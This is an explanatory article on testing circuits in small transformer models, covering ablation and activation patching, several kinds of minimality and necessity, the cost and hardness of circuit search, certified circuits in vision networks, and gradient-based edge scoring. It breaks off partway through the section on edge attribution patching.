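# Minimality and necessity of circuits found in small transformer models

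## Circuits in transformers and how parts are removed to test them

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or repeating a word that came earlier. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained network's internal parts to recover the algorithms it has learned. Most circuits discussed today are in transformers, the type of network behind language models. After finding a circuit, researchers still need to ask whether the model needs every part of it. The circuit may include parts that the behaviour doesn't depend on, and it may leave out others that would have done the same job. Researchers test this by removing parts and measuring how the output changes, so it matters what they put in place of a removed part and which claim they take the result to support.

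### The model as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a long vector, the residual stream, which the model's components read and add to. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position up to the current one, a head computes a weight by matching a query vector from the current position against a key vector from that position. It then adds a weighted sum of value vectors from these positions to the residual stream at the current position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks act on each position separately through a layer of simple units called neurons. Finally, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

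Each component adds its output to the stream without overwriting what is already there. If the stream enters a layer as x, the heads h₁ to hₙ change it to x + h₁(x) + … + hₙ(x), and the MLP block adds one more term. The input to a late component is therefore a sum in which each earlier component's output is a separate term, and a researcher can change that term for one later component without changing it for the others. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks (or, at a finer grain, single neurons), with an edge from one node to another whenever the second reads the first one's output. GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019), which was used in much of the early work on circuits, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted 32,923 edges in it, treating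 the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate destinations.

A circuit is a subset of a transformer's computational graph. To test a circuit by itself, a researcher keeps the values that travel along its edges and ablates the rest, replacing them with values that no longer carry the original information. Ablating an edge is more precise than ablating a node, because it changes the input to one component rather than to every later component. The two methods can give very different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for a copying task in five models from Pythia, a family of open models in a range of sizes. It scored each circuit once with every outgoing edge of its source nodes kept, and once with only the edges that the search had picked. Keeping every outgoing edge raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points,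 so testing a circuit by its nodes can greatly overstate how well its selected edges perform the task.

### Four tasks

Researchers often study the same few behaviours, partly because each has a clear right answer and partly because later researchers wanted to test their methods on circuits that others had already described. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model must name the other. In induction, the model must continue a repeated sequence the way it continued last time. In the greater-than task, the model must give an end year for a war or a strike that is later than its start year. In docstring completion, the model must name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function.

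| Task | Example prompt | Right continuation | Model | Edges in the model | Edges in the hand-found circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 32,923 | 1,041 |
| Induction | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" | "ley" | 2 layers, attention heads only | 305 | none |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | any number from "18" up | GPT-2 small | 32,923 | 262 |
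| Docstring | a function with arguments load, size, files and last, whose docstring has covered load and size and breaks off at ":param" | "files" | 4 layers, attention heads only | 1,377 | 37 |

The edge counts in the last column come from Conmy and colleagues, who translated the hand-found circuits into their own graph. The people who found those circuits had mostly described them as groups of heads, so the counts involve some judgement about which connections to include.

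### What goes in place of a removed part

The simplest way to remove a part of a model is to replace its output with zero. This choice is arbitrary, because later components may rely on the part's average output as a constant offset, and removing that offset can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation replaces it with the part's output on one other input. Both remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For that reason, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) concluded in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it.

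The other input is usually a corrupted prompt, a near copy of the clean prompt with a key fact changed. In the IOI sentence, the second "John" can be changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. A name still occurs twice, so a head that detects only repetition has the same output on both prompts, and swapping that output changes nothing. Using three unrelated names instead removes the repetition, so swapping the head's output then has an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise narrow changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a circuit, since a test with a narrow change shows only that the circuit accounts for that change.

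Activation patching is the name for the swap itself. It takes three runs of the model: one on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one in which a chosen internal value comes from the other run while the rest of the computation proceeds as normal. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored clean values in a corrupted run and rescaled the result as

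(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 then means that the patch achieved nothing and 1 that it brought back the whole behaviour. Components add to the logit difference more or less linearly, and a component that raises both names equally drops out of it, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most. It has a trap all the same. A corrupted run often favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model will pull that answer down and look like a partial recovery. The main alternative, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the full set of output probabilities with the original model's and so penalises any departure, including ones that have nothing to do with the task.

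The choice of replacement value can change the results greatly, and no value seems to be right for every model. Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, a search algorithm that goes through the graph from output to input and drops every edge whose ablation reduces performance by less than a set threshold. They ran it on two transformers compiled from short programs, whose true circuits were therefore known. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with values from corrupted inputs. On the docstring model, corrupted values worked better. At the same threshold, they gave a circuit of 98 edges with a logit difference of 0.32, against 0.48 for the full model, while zeros gave 177 edges and a logit difference of about −2.9, so the larger circuit assigned higher logits to wrong answers than to correct ones.

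Another method, now less common, is to add random noise to the input embeddings. Zhang and Nanda found that with this noise, one early head in GPT-2 small appeared to hurt performance on the IOI task, although earlier work had shown that it helped. The noise had largely destroyed the head's normal attention pattern, so the result did not reflect how the head works on real text.

### Noising and denoising

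Patching can run in either direction. Noising starts from a clean run and corrupts a part to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores a part to see whether the behaviour comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary gates to show that the two methods are not symmetric.

Noising corrupts a component in a clean run, and denoising restores a component in a corrupted run. Suppose component C produces the answer only when it gets the right input from both A and B, like an AND gate. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. Now suppose C needs the right input from only one of them, like an OR gate. Denoising any of the three brings the answer back, but noising finds only C, because when A or B is corrupted the other still carries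 the signal. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like an AND gate, and two heads that do the same job in parallel behave like an OR gate. So if noising a component has no effect, the component may be unused, or another component may do the same job.

Denoising can also mislead. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising shows that the neuron by itself is sufficient, which is true but not very informative, because the neuron's clean value already reflects what the head copied. Denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of points through which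 all the needed information passes, and this set can be far smaller than the set of components that produced the information.

Miller and colleagues set out four tests of a whole circuit, which corrupt or restore either the circuit or everything outside it. Corrupting the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and restoring it in a corrupted run should bring the behaviour back. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run should leave the behaviour intact, and restoring everything outside it in a corrupted run should not bring the behaviour back. Restoring the circuit and corrupting everything outside it both seem to test whether the circuit is enough, but the second is stricter. When the circuit's nodes are restored in a corrupted run, clean information can leak out of them along edges that the circuit does not include. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit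 prevents this.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model, which performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Across 100,000 sentences, the model's average logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, and it ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one, so *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calculates that an average of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of roughly 33 to 1.

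Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked first for heads with an important direct effect on the logits, then for heads that fed those, and so on, and ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads in seven classes. In the sentence about Mary and John, three duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads produce the same signal indirectly, through the word that follows the first "John". Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes three name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, though Wang and colleagues could only guess why. Eight backup name movers copy the name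 when the ordinary name movers are removed.

They judged the circuit by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. When every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. They tested this by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a greedy search for heads whose removal would make the two differ found sets that produced a gap of 3.09 between their logit differences, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. A circuit is minimal if it has no idle parts. Every head passed this test, but the threshold was low.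 With some suitable set of other heads already removed, removing the head had to change the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's original value.

Wang and colleagues left all MLP blocks in place, so the circuit they tested was 26 heads plus the intact MLPs. The model cannot do the task once all MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. Wang and colleagues drew the circuit as a set of connections but, as Miller and colleagues note, tested it by removing whole heads.

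### Five claims about a circuit

When someone says that a circuit "is responsible for" a behaviour, any of five things may be meant:

- The circuit suffices. With everything outside it ablated, the behaviour survives.
- The model fails without it. With the circuit ablated and the rest of the model left alone, the behaviour goes.
- Each part is needed. Ablating any one part does damage.
- Nothing smaller would do, where "smaller" still has to be given an exact sense.
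- No other circuit would do.

Wang and colleagues use an imaginary model that shows a circuit can have some of these properties without the others. Two identical chains of components run side by side, and either can produce the answer. One chain is therefore a sufficient circuit, and if the chains are as short as possible, no smaller circuit would be sufficient. But the full model still works without that chain because the other one produces the answer, which also means the circuit is not unique. Whether a link is needed depends on the setting, since the circuit running alone needs every link while the full model needs none of them in particular. By contrast, the model in the Nobel example fails without the head, but the head is far from sufficient on its own.

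Most published work has tested only whether a circuit is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda write that researchers, themselves included, typically don't claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of components. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head IOI circuit with a reduced version that left out the backup and negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. Going by the class sizes, the reduced circuit has 13 heads. It came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, and they judged it about as faithful as the full circuit, so half the heads would have been enough if sufficiency were the only criterion. They kept the larger circuit because it holds up better when heads are removed.

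*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies a separate statistical test to each of three of the claims. A circuit for induction in the two-layer model passed two of the tests. When the circuit was removed, the remaining model's scores had no detectable relation to the original's, which indicates that the model depends on the circuit, and the test for superfluous edges found none. The circuit failed the test of sufficiency, which sets a strict standard of equivalence to the full model. It did better than the full model on only 3% of inputs, whereas an equivalent circuit would do so on about half.

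The opposite mismatch appears in newer and larger models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how GPT-2 and three models of three to four billion parameters distinguish living from lifeless things. The circuits that suffice are often large and spread out, but ablating just the 20 highest-ranked edges from the full model pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. The paper takes this as evidence of a compact necessary core. The result shows that the models fail when all 20 edges are removed together, but not that each edge is necessary, since removing a few of them could account for most of the drop.

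The strongest claim is that no other circuit would do, and it has held up least well. It can only concern alternatives that do not contain the circuit, because the whole model also reproduces the behaviour, as will most circuits that add idle parts to a working one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents a theorem that circuits, understood as sparse sets of edges that preserve a behaviour within a tolerance, need not be unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for one copying task by repeating the search and varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but the tests detected no difference in what they did.

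### Why the models are small

One experiment can test whether a circuit is sufficient. A claim that nothing smaller or nothing else would work concerns every circuit that wasn't tested, and the number of possible circuits doubles with each part added to the graph. The two-layer induction model has 16 heads and therefore 65,536 possible sets of heads, few enough to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. The induction model's 305 edges form about 10⁹² subsets, so even in a model this small, a claim that no smaller set of edges would work normally rests on less than a full search. Removing edges two at a time would take about 46,000 experiments in the induction model and about 540 million in GPT-2 small. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with two billion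 parameters, and notes that finding a minimal circuit is intractable in general.

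## Deciding which kind of minimality is claimed

The claim that a circuit is minimal can mean several things. If a researcher removes the parts of a circuit one at a time and every removal does damage, then no single part can be removed on its own. But it might still be possible to remove two or three parts together, and a smaller circuit might exist elsewhere in the model.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality. All four depend on a faithfulness test, a rule for deciding whether a circuit matches the full model closely enough. The rule might be that the average KL divergence between the two stays below some threshold. It also has to fix the inputs and the values that replace everything outside the circuit. A circuit that passes the test is

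- quasi-minimal if it contains at least one part whose removal makes it fail,
- locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail,
- subset-minimal if removing any group of parts, of whatever size, makes it fail,
- cardinally minimal if no circuit with fewer parts passes.

Each kind implies the ones above it in the list. Quasi-minimality is very weak, since a circuit with one necessary part and a thousand unnecessary ones is quasi-minimal. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced it for neural networks in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* because a computer can find quasi-minimal circuits quickly, which is not true for most of the stronger kinds of circuit they studied.

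### A worked example

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of minimality with a six-node network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines the values of its nodes by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Node | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ | 0 |

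Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, v₆ adds nothing, and the network outputs x₂. Removing a node means setting it to 0. A circuit passes the test only if it outputs x₂ for every combination of inputs.

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} passes, because x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ = x₂. Without v₁ it outputs 0, and without v₂ or v₃ it outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves {v₁}, which still outputs x₂. Testing one removal at a time misses this because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing only one of them changes the output.

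The circuit {v₂, v₄} also passes, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Alone, v₂ gives x₁ and v₄ gives x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the circuit is subset-minimal. But it is twice the size of {v₁}, which is the only cardinally minimal circuit. Pruning {v₂, v₄} can't produce {v₁}, because v₁ isn't in it.

| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinally minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six nodes | yes | no | no | no |
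| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v₂, v₄} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {v₁} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Hadad and colleagues offer the five-node circuit as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal, but it is locally minimal. Removing v₁ leaves an output of 0, removing v₂ or v₃ leaves x₁ ⊕ x₂, and removing v₄ or v₅ leaves x₁. The full network would have been a correct example, because removing v₆ from it has no effect.

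Exactly the same circuits pass if we set all the removed nodes to their values on one other input instead of to zero, because the nodes outside a passing circuit still cancel one another.

### What this means for necessity

In the XOR network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both faithful circuits, and they have no node in common. So no node is indispensable, meaning that it belongs to every faithful circuit. But removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network breaks it, so a researcher who ablated nodes one at a time would report that five of the six nodes are necessary.

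Both findings are correct. Removing v₂ leaves nothing to cancel v₃, whose value then corrupts the output. The knockout therefore does damage even though the behaviour doesn't need v₂. Knocking out an indispensable component always causes damage, because every circuit without that component fails, including the rest of the model. But damage from a knockout doesn't show that every faithful circuit contains the component.

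A component can belong to a minimal circuit without being necessary in a knockout test. In Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical chains, each link belongs to a minimal circuit, yet the full model works without that link. A component can also be necessary in a knockout test without being indispensable.

Adolfi and colleagues use "necessary" in yet another sense. They formally define a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. In the XOR network, {v₁, v₂, v₃} qualifies because every faithful circuit contains at least one of the three. Ablating the whole set therefore disables every way of producing the answer, even though no single node in it is indispensable. Elsewhere they informally describe necessary circuits as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share, which is a much stronger condition. When a paper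 calls a circuit necessary, the reader has to check which of these senses the test supports.

### Three ways to search, and their costs

Hadad and colleagues analyse three simple procedures for shrinking a circuit, and measure the computation each one needs by the number of times it runs the faithfulness test.

Greedy removal starts from the full model and goes through the parts once, dropping each part whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. ACDC works this way. The result is faithful but may not be locally minimal, because a part kept early on can become removable after later parts are dropped. In general, greedy removal is guaranteed only to pass through a quasi-minimal circuit at some point.

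Exhaustive greedy removal repeats its pass over the parts until a whole pass removes nothing. By then every remaining part has failed its removal test, so the result is locally minimal. In the worst case each pass removes only one part, so the number of tests grows with the square of the number of parts.

Binary search lists the parts in some order and removes the first half. If the rest still passes, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back, halving the uncertain stretch each time. It stops when it finds a part that can't be removed along with all the parts before it, although those earlier parts can be removed without harm. The remaining circuit is quasi-minimal because removing that part is known to break it.

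The table applies these costs to the edge counts of two models from the previous section.

| Procedure | Guarantee for the result | Tests for n parts | Induction model, 305 edges | GPT-2 small, 32,923 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | 9 | 16 |
| Greedy, one pass | faithful | n | 305 | 32,923 |
| Greedy, repeated passes | locally minimal | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 46,665 | up to 542 million |

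None of the three methods guarantees a subset-minimal circuit. On the XOR network, greedy removal drops only v₆, leaving five nodes, regardless of the order or number of passes. Binary search can do better by luck because it removes several nodes at once. It reaches {v₁, v₄, v₅} in two tests with the order v₂, v₃, v₆, v₄, v₅, v₁, but removes nothing with the order v₁ to v₆.

Ordinary addition has the same problem as XOR. Hadad and colleagues give a network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, where ReLU is a standard neuron function that leaves positive numbers unchanged. Removing any one of the three terms makes the output wrong, but the first two can be removed together without changing it. They also show how to add any number of such cancelling pairs. A transformer's residual stream is also a sum, so if two heads write opposite vectors to it, removing heads one at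 a time could fail to show that the pair is unnecessary.

A researcher can check directly whether a small circuit is subset-minimal by testing every subset. The reduced IOI circuit of 13 heads has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test on GPT-2 small. The full circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, and the 37-edge docstring circuit has about 137 billion.

### When adding parts never hurts

Greedy removal fails on the XOR network because adding a part to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, {v₁} passes the faithfulness test, but {v₁, v₂} does not. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness test monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful.

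With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. If the final circuit C contained a smaller faithful circuit C′, some part of C would not be in C′. When the procedure tested that part, the working circuit still contained all of C, so it would still have contained C′ without the part. By monotonicity, the circuit without the part would have passed, and the procedure would have dropped the part, which contradicts its being in C.

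Monotonicity also makes knockout necessity equivalent to indispensability. If the full model fails without some component, then every circuit that lacks the component is contained in a failing circuit and so fails too, which means that every faithful circuit includes the component. Researchers rely on monotonicity, usually without saying so, when they infer "the behaviour requires this head" from "the model breaks without this head".

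Common faithfulness tests don't always have this property. For example, a test might require a circuit's logit difference to be close to the model's. Adding a negative name mover head from the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference, which could make a passing circuit fail.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotonic under two conditions. First, the circuit must match the model on a whole range of inputs, even when the parts outside it are set to any values they take on inputs from a range at least as wide. Second, a combination of values that different parts take on different inputs must still count as one the network can reach. Adding a part to the circuit then only means that the part computes its own value, which the test had already allowed for.

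Such a test is stricter than the usual one and can give a very different answer. Suppose that in the XOR network each removed node can take any value it ever takes, independently of the others. Then {v₁} fails, because v₂ and v₃ no longer have to match and so may not cancel. Only circuits that contain all of v₁ to v₅ pass, so all five nodes are indispensable and the smallest circuit has five nodes instead of one. Both answers are correct, because the usual test checks whether v₁ is enough when the rest of the network is in a consistent state, while the stricter test checks whether it is enough whatever the other nodes are doing.

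### Bounding the smallest size

Even with a monotonic test, greedy removal can end at a circuit that isn't the smallest, because the outcome depends on the order of removal. Hadad and colleagues instead approach the smallest size through what they call blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts such that every circuit that contains none of them fails. With a monotonic test, the blocking sets are the groups whose removal makes the full model fail.

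A faithful circuit must contain at least one part from every blocking set. Conversely, any circuit that contains a part from every blocking set is faithful, because the parts left out of an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set. So the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest collection that includes a part from every blocking set, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set.

In the OR gate from the previous section, C needs the right input from only one of A and B. Removing C breaks the behaviour, so {C} is a blocking set, while removing A or B alone does nothing. Single removals therefore show only that a faithful circuit has at least one part. Removing A and B together also breaks the behaviour, so {A, B} is a second blocking set. The smallest sets that include a member of each blocking set are {A, C} and {B, C}. Both are faithful, so the smallest faithful circuit has two parts.

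The algorithm works the same way on larger networks. It removes each part on its own, then every pair, then every triple, up to some limit, and records the groups whose removal breaks the model, called blocking sets. It then computes a minimum hitting set. If this set passes the faithfulness test, it is cardinally minimal. If it fails, its size is still a lower bound, because a faithful circuit must include at least one part from every blocking set, including those the search hasn't reached. Finding a minimum hitting set is hard in theory, but existing solvers often manage it in practice. The number of removals is a more serious obstacle, because the induction model's 305 edges already form about 4.7 million triples.

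Without monotonicity, the bound can be false. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full model, so the method would set a lower bound of five nodes. It would then test those five, find them faithful and return them as the smallest circuit, although the smallest faithful circuit has only one node.

### Certified circuits in vision networks

A faithfulness test on sampled inputs can't guarantee that a circuit is faithful on other inputs, and if the sample is too easy, the test may accept a circuit that is too small. Hadad and colleagues compared sampled tests with certified ones on small vision networks, not transformers. They joined each network to a copy of the candidate circuit that received the same image, and ran α,β-CROWN, a program that proves bounds on a neural network's output, on the pair. A circuit passed if the program could prove that its output stayed within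 a fixed tolerance of the model's for every image in a small neighbourhood of the given images. For the classifiers, this output was the logit of the correct class.

They ran greedy removal with each kind of test on at least 100 batches of three images per network, finding one circuit per batch. The networks classified photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or predicted a control value for a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The parts were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect local image patterns, in the others. "Robust" in the table means that the circuit matched the model across the whole neighbourhood, as all the certified circuits do by construction.

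| Network | Parts | Sampled: mean size | Sampled: share robust | Sampled: seconds | Certified: mean size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 | 15.8 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

The certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, by less than one filter on average for traffic signs and about three neurons for digits. Yet most of the sampled circuits failed on some input very close to the images used to find them, so some parts that appear unnecessary in a sampled test do matter on nearly identical inputs. Certification took thousands of times longer than sampling, close to 50 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

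The number of parts a circuit needs also depends on how wide a neighbourhood it has to cover. For the digit network, certified circuits grew from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons as the permitted change to each pixel rose from 0.005 to 0.05. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust.

A second experiment held the image fixed and varied the values that replaced the removed parts. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation matched the model across the whole range of replacement values in only 33% to 63% of cases. Certified circuits for the digit network were robust and smaller, with 17.0 neurons against 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. They were probably smaller because the range of replacement values was narrow. The values came from images almost identical to the original, so they disturbed the network less than zeros or averages over the training data would.

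Hadad and colleagues then tried the three kinds of search on 50 single digit images, with a test that varied the input and the replacement values together. Binary search was fastest and left the largest circuits, while greedy removal took longer and left smaller ones. The hitting-set method was slowest and needed thousands of proofs per image, even with blocking sets of at most three neurons. No circuit was smaller than the lower bound on size from the hitting sets. Some greedy circuits matched that bound, and some of the hitting sets also passed the test, which would make them cardinally minimal.

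These bounds are a little less secure than the theorem implies. The program took all the replacement values from one nearby image at a time, but the proof of monotonicity also requires that values from different images can be combined, which an ordinary network does not guarantee. In one run the empty circuit passed, and Hadad and colleagues left that case out. If an empty circuit can pass, the test's tolerance is too loose to support any claim about which parts of the model are necessary.

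The method is some way from working on language models. Hadad and colleagues note that proving such bounds remains a major challenge for transformers. Text also changes in whole tokens, so a researcher would have to decide what counts as a small neighbourhood of a prompt.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Faster computers alone won't close the gap between what these procedures guarantee and what researchers want to claim. Adolfi and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a part, and found that deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size for one given input is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

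Their proof uses a problem known to be hard, which is finding a clique of k points in a graph, meaning k points that are all connected to each other. They build a network with one neuron for each point and one for each connection. A connection's neuron fires only if the neurons for both its endpoints fire. The output fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 connection neurons fire, because a clique of k points has that many connections. The network then has a sufficient circuit with just enough neurons for k points and their connections exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points. A fast method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the clique problem quickly. The network has only four layers, so the problem remains hard even for shallow models.

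The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the model on every possible input. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but even checking it on all inputs is hard. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient approximation algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, as well as several weaker guarantees. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal breaks the model is NP-complete for one input, and finding a small necessary circuit, in their sense, is at least as hard. They leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit when there is no limit on its size.

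Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find for a given input with the binary search described above. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference explains the mixed record of ACDC and similar methods. These methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to find minimal circuits reliably, but they are well suited to finding circuits with some vital parts and an unknown number of idle ones.

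These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that it stays manageable to check whether any combination of parts within a small chosen group can be removed without changing the output, because the number of tests depends mainly on the size of the group. For the eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit, that would be 256 combinations.

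Neuroscientists face similar questions about real neurons. They call a set of neurons "vital" if silencing it eliminates a behaviour and "degenerate" if it is enough for the behaviour by itself. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that finding minimal degenerate sets, or the set of vital neurons, is PSPACE-hard, which is thought to be harder than NP-hard. But in the paper's setting, just simulating the circuit is already PSPACE-hard. Running a transformer on a prompt takes little compute, so this source of difficulty doesn't apply to transformer circuits.

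### How the choice of parts changes the answer

All of this assumes a fixed list of parts, but the researcher chooses that list, for instance by treating an MLP block as one node or as thousands of neurons. A finer division is likely to reveal more idle parts, but *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that it can also hide them.

In their example, node A performs the task perfectly by itself, node O always outputs 0, and the model adds the two outputs. Removing O changes nothing, so the circuit {A, O} is not minimal. Now suppose O consists of two smaller nodes, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs +1, and the researcher treats them as separate parts. Setting either to zero changes the sum and makes the answer wrong. Removing any single node now breaks the circuit, so the full circuit is locally minimal, even though the model computes the same thing as before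 and A is still enough.

The full circuit is again not minimal if the researcher also counts the point where −1 and +1 are added together as a node, because removing that node removes both at once and does no harm.

Mean ablation would avoid the problem here, because it would replace the constant −1 with its average, which is also −1. It wouldn't help with cancelling parts whose values vary with the input, such as the two ReLU terms in the earlier example, because replacing one of them with its average leaves the other uncancelled.

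Niels and Iván use the same example against the minimality criterion that Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit. That criterion tests each part after removing some of the others. The circuit of A, −1 and +1 meets the minimality, faithfulness and completeness criteria, and so does A alone. The minimality criterion also doesn't distinguish between removals that improve performance and removals that worsen it. The circuit of A and −1 performs the task badly, and removing −1 would repair it completely, but −1 counts as a needed part because removing it changes performance so much. Niels and Iván conclude that the score should cover every subset of parts, not just single nodes. A subset-minimality test would detect the cancelling pair at either level of detail because it includes removing −1 and +1 together, while the statistical tests that examine one edge at a time would miss it.

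## Scoring edges by gradients and where the scores go wrong

Every search described so far tests a part by removing it and rerunning the model. On GPT-2 small, one pass over the edges takes 32,923 runs, each covering a whole set of prompts. Many researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge, which takes seconds, and keep the edges with the largest estimates. This finds most of the important edges, but some estimates are badly wrong. Researchers have to know which estimates are wrong to claim that one part is necessary and another is not.

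### From removing edges to scoring them

ACDC measures each edge's effect exactly. When it drops an edge, that edge keeps its corrupted value for the rest of the search. Later edges are therefore tested in a network that already lacks the dropped ones, so the result depends on the order of the tests.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead scores all the edges in the intact model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, derived it from activation patching. Let L be the metric, such as the logit difference, and let e be the value that travels along an edge. Patching changes e from e_clean to e_corr while the prompt stays clean. A first-order Taylor expansion follows the slope of L at the clean value in a straight line:

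L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e.

The last term is the EAP score, the change in activation times the gradient.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The forward passes, one on each prompt, give the change in every node's output. The backward pass gives the slope of L with respect to every node's input. The score for the edge from node i to node j is the product of the change in i's output and the slope with respect to j's input. The researcher then averages the scores over prompts, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

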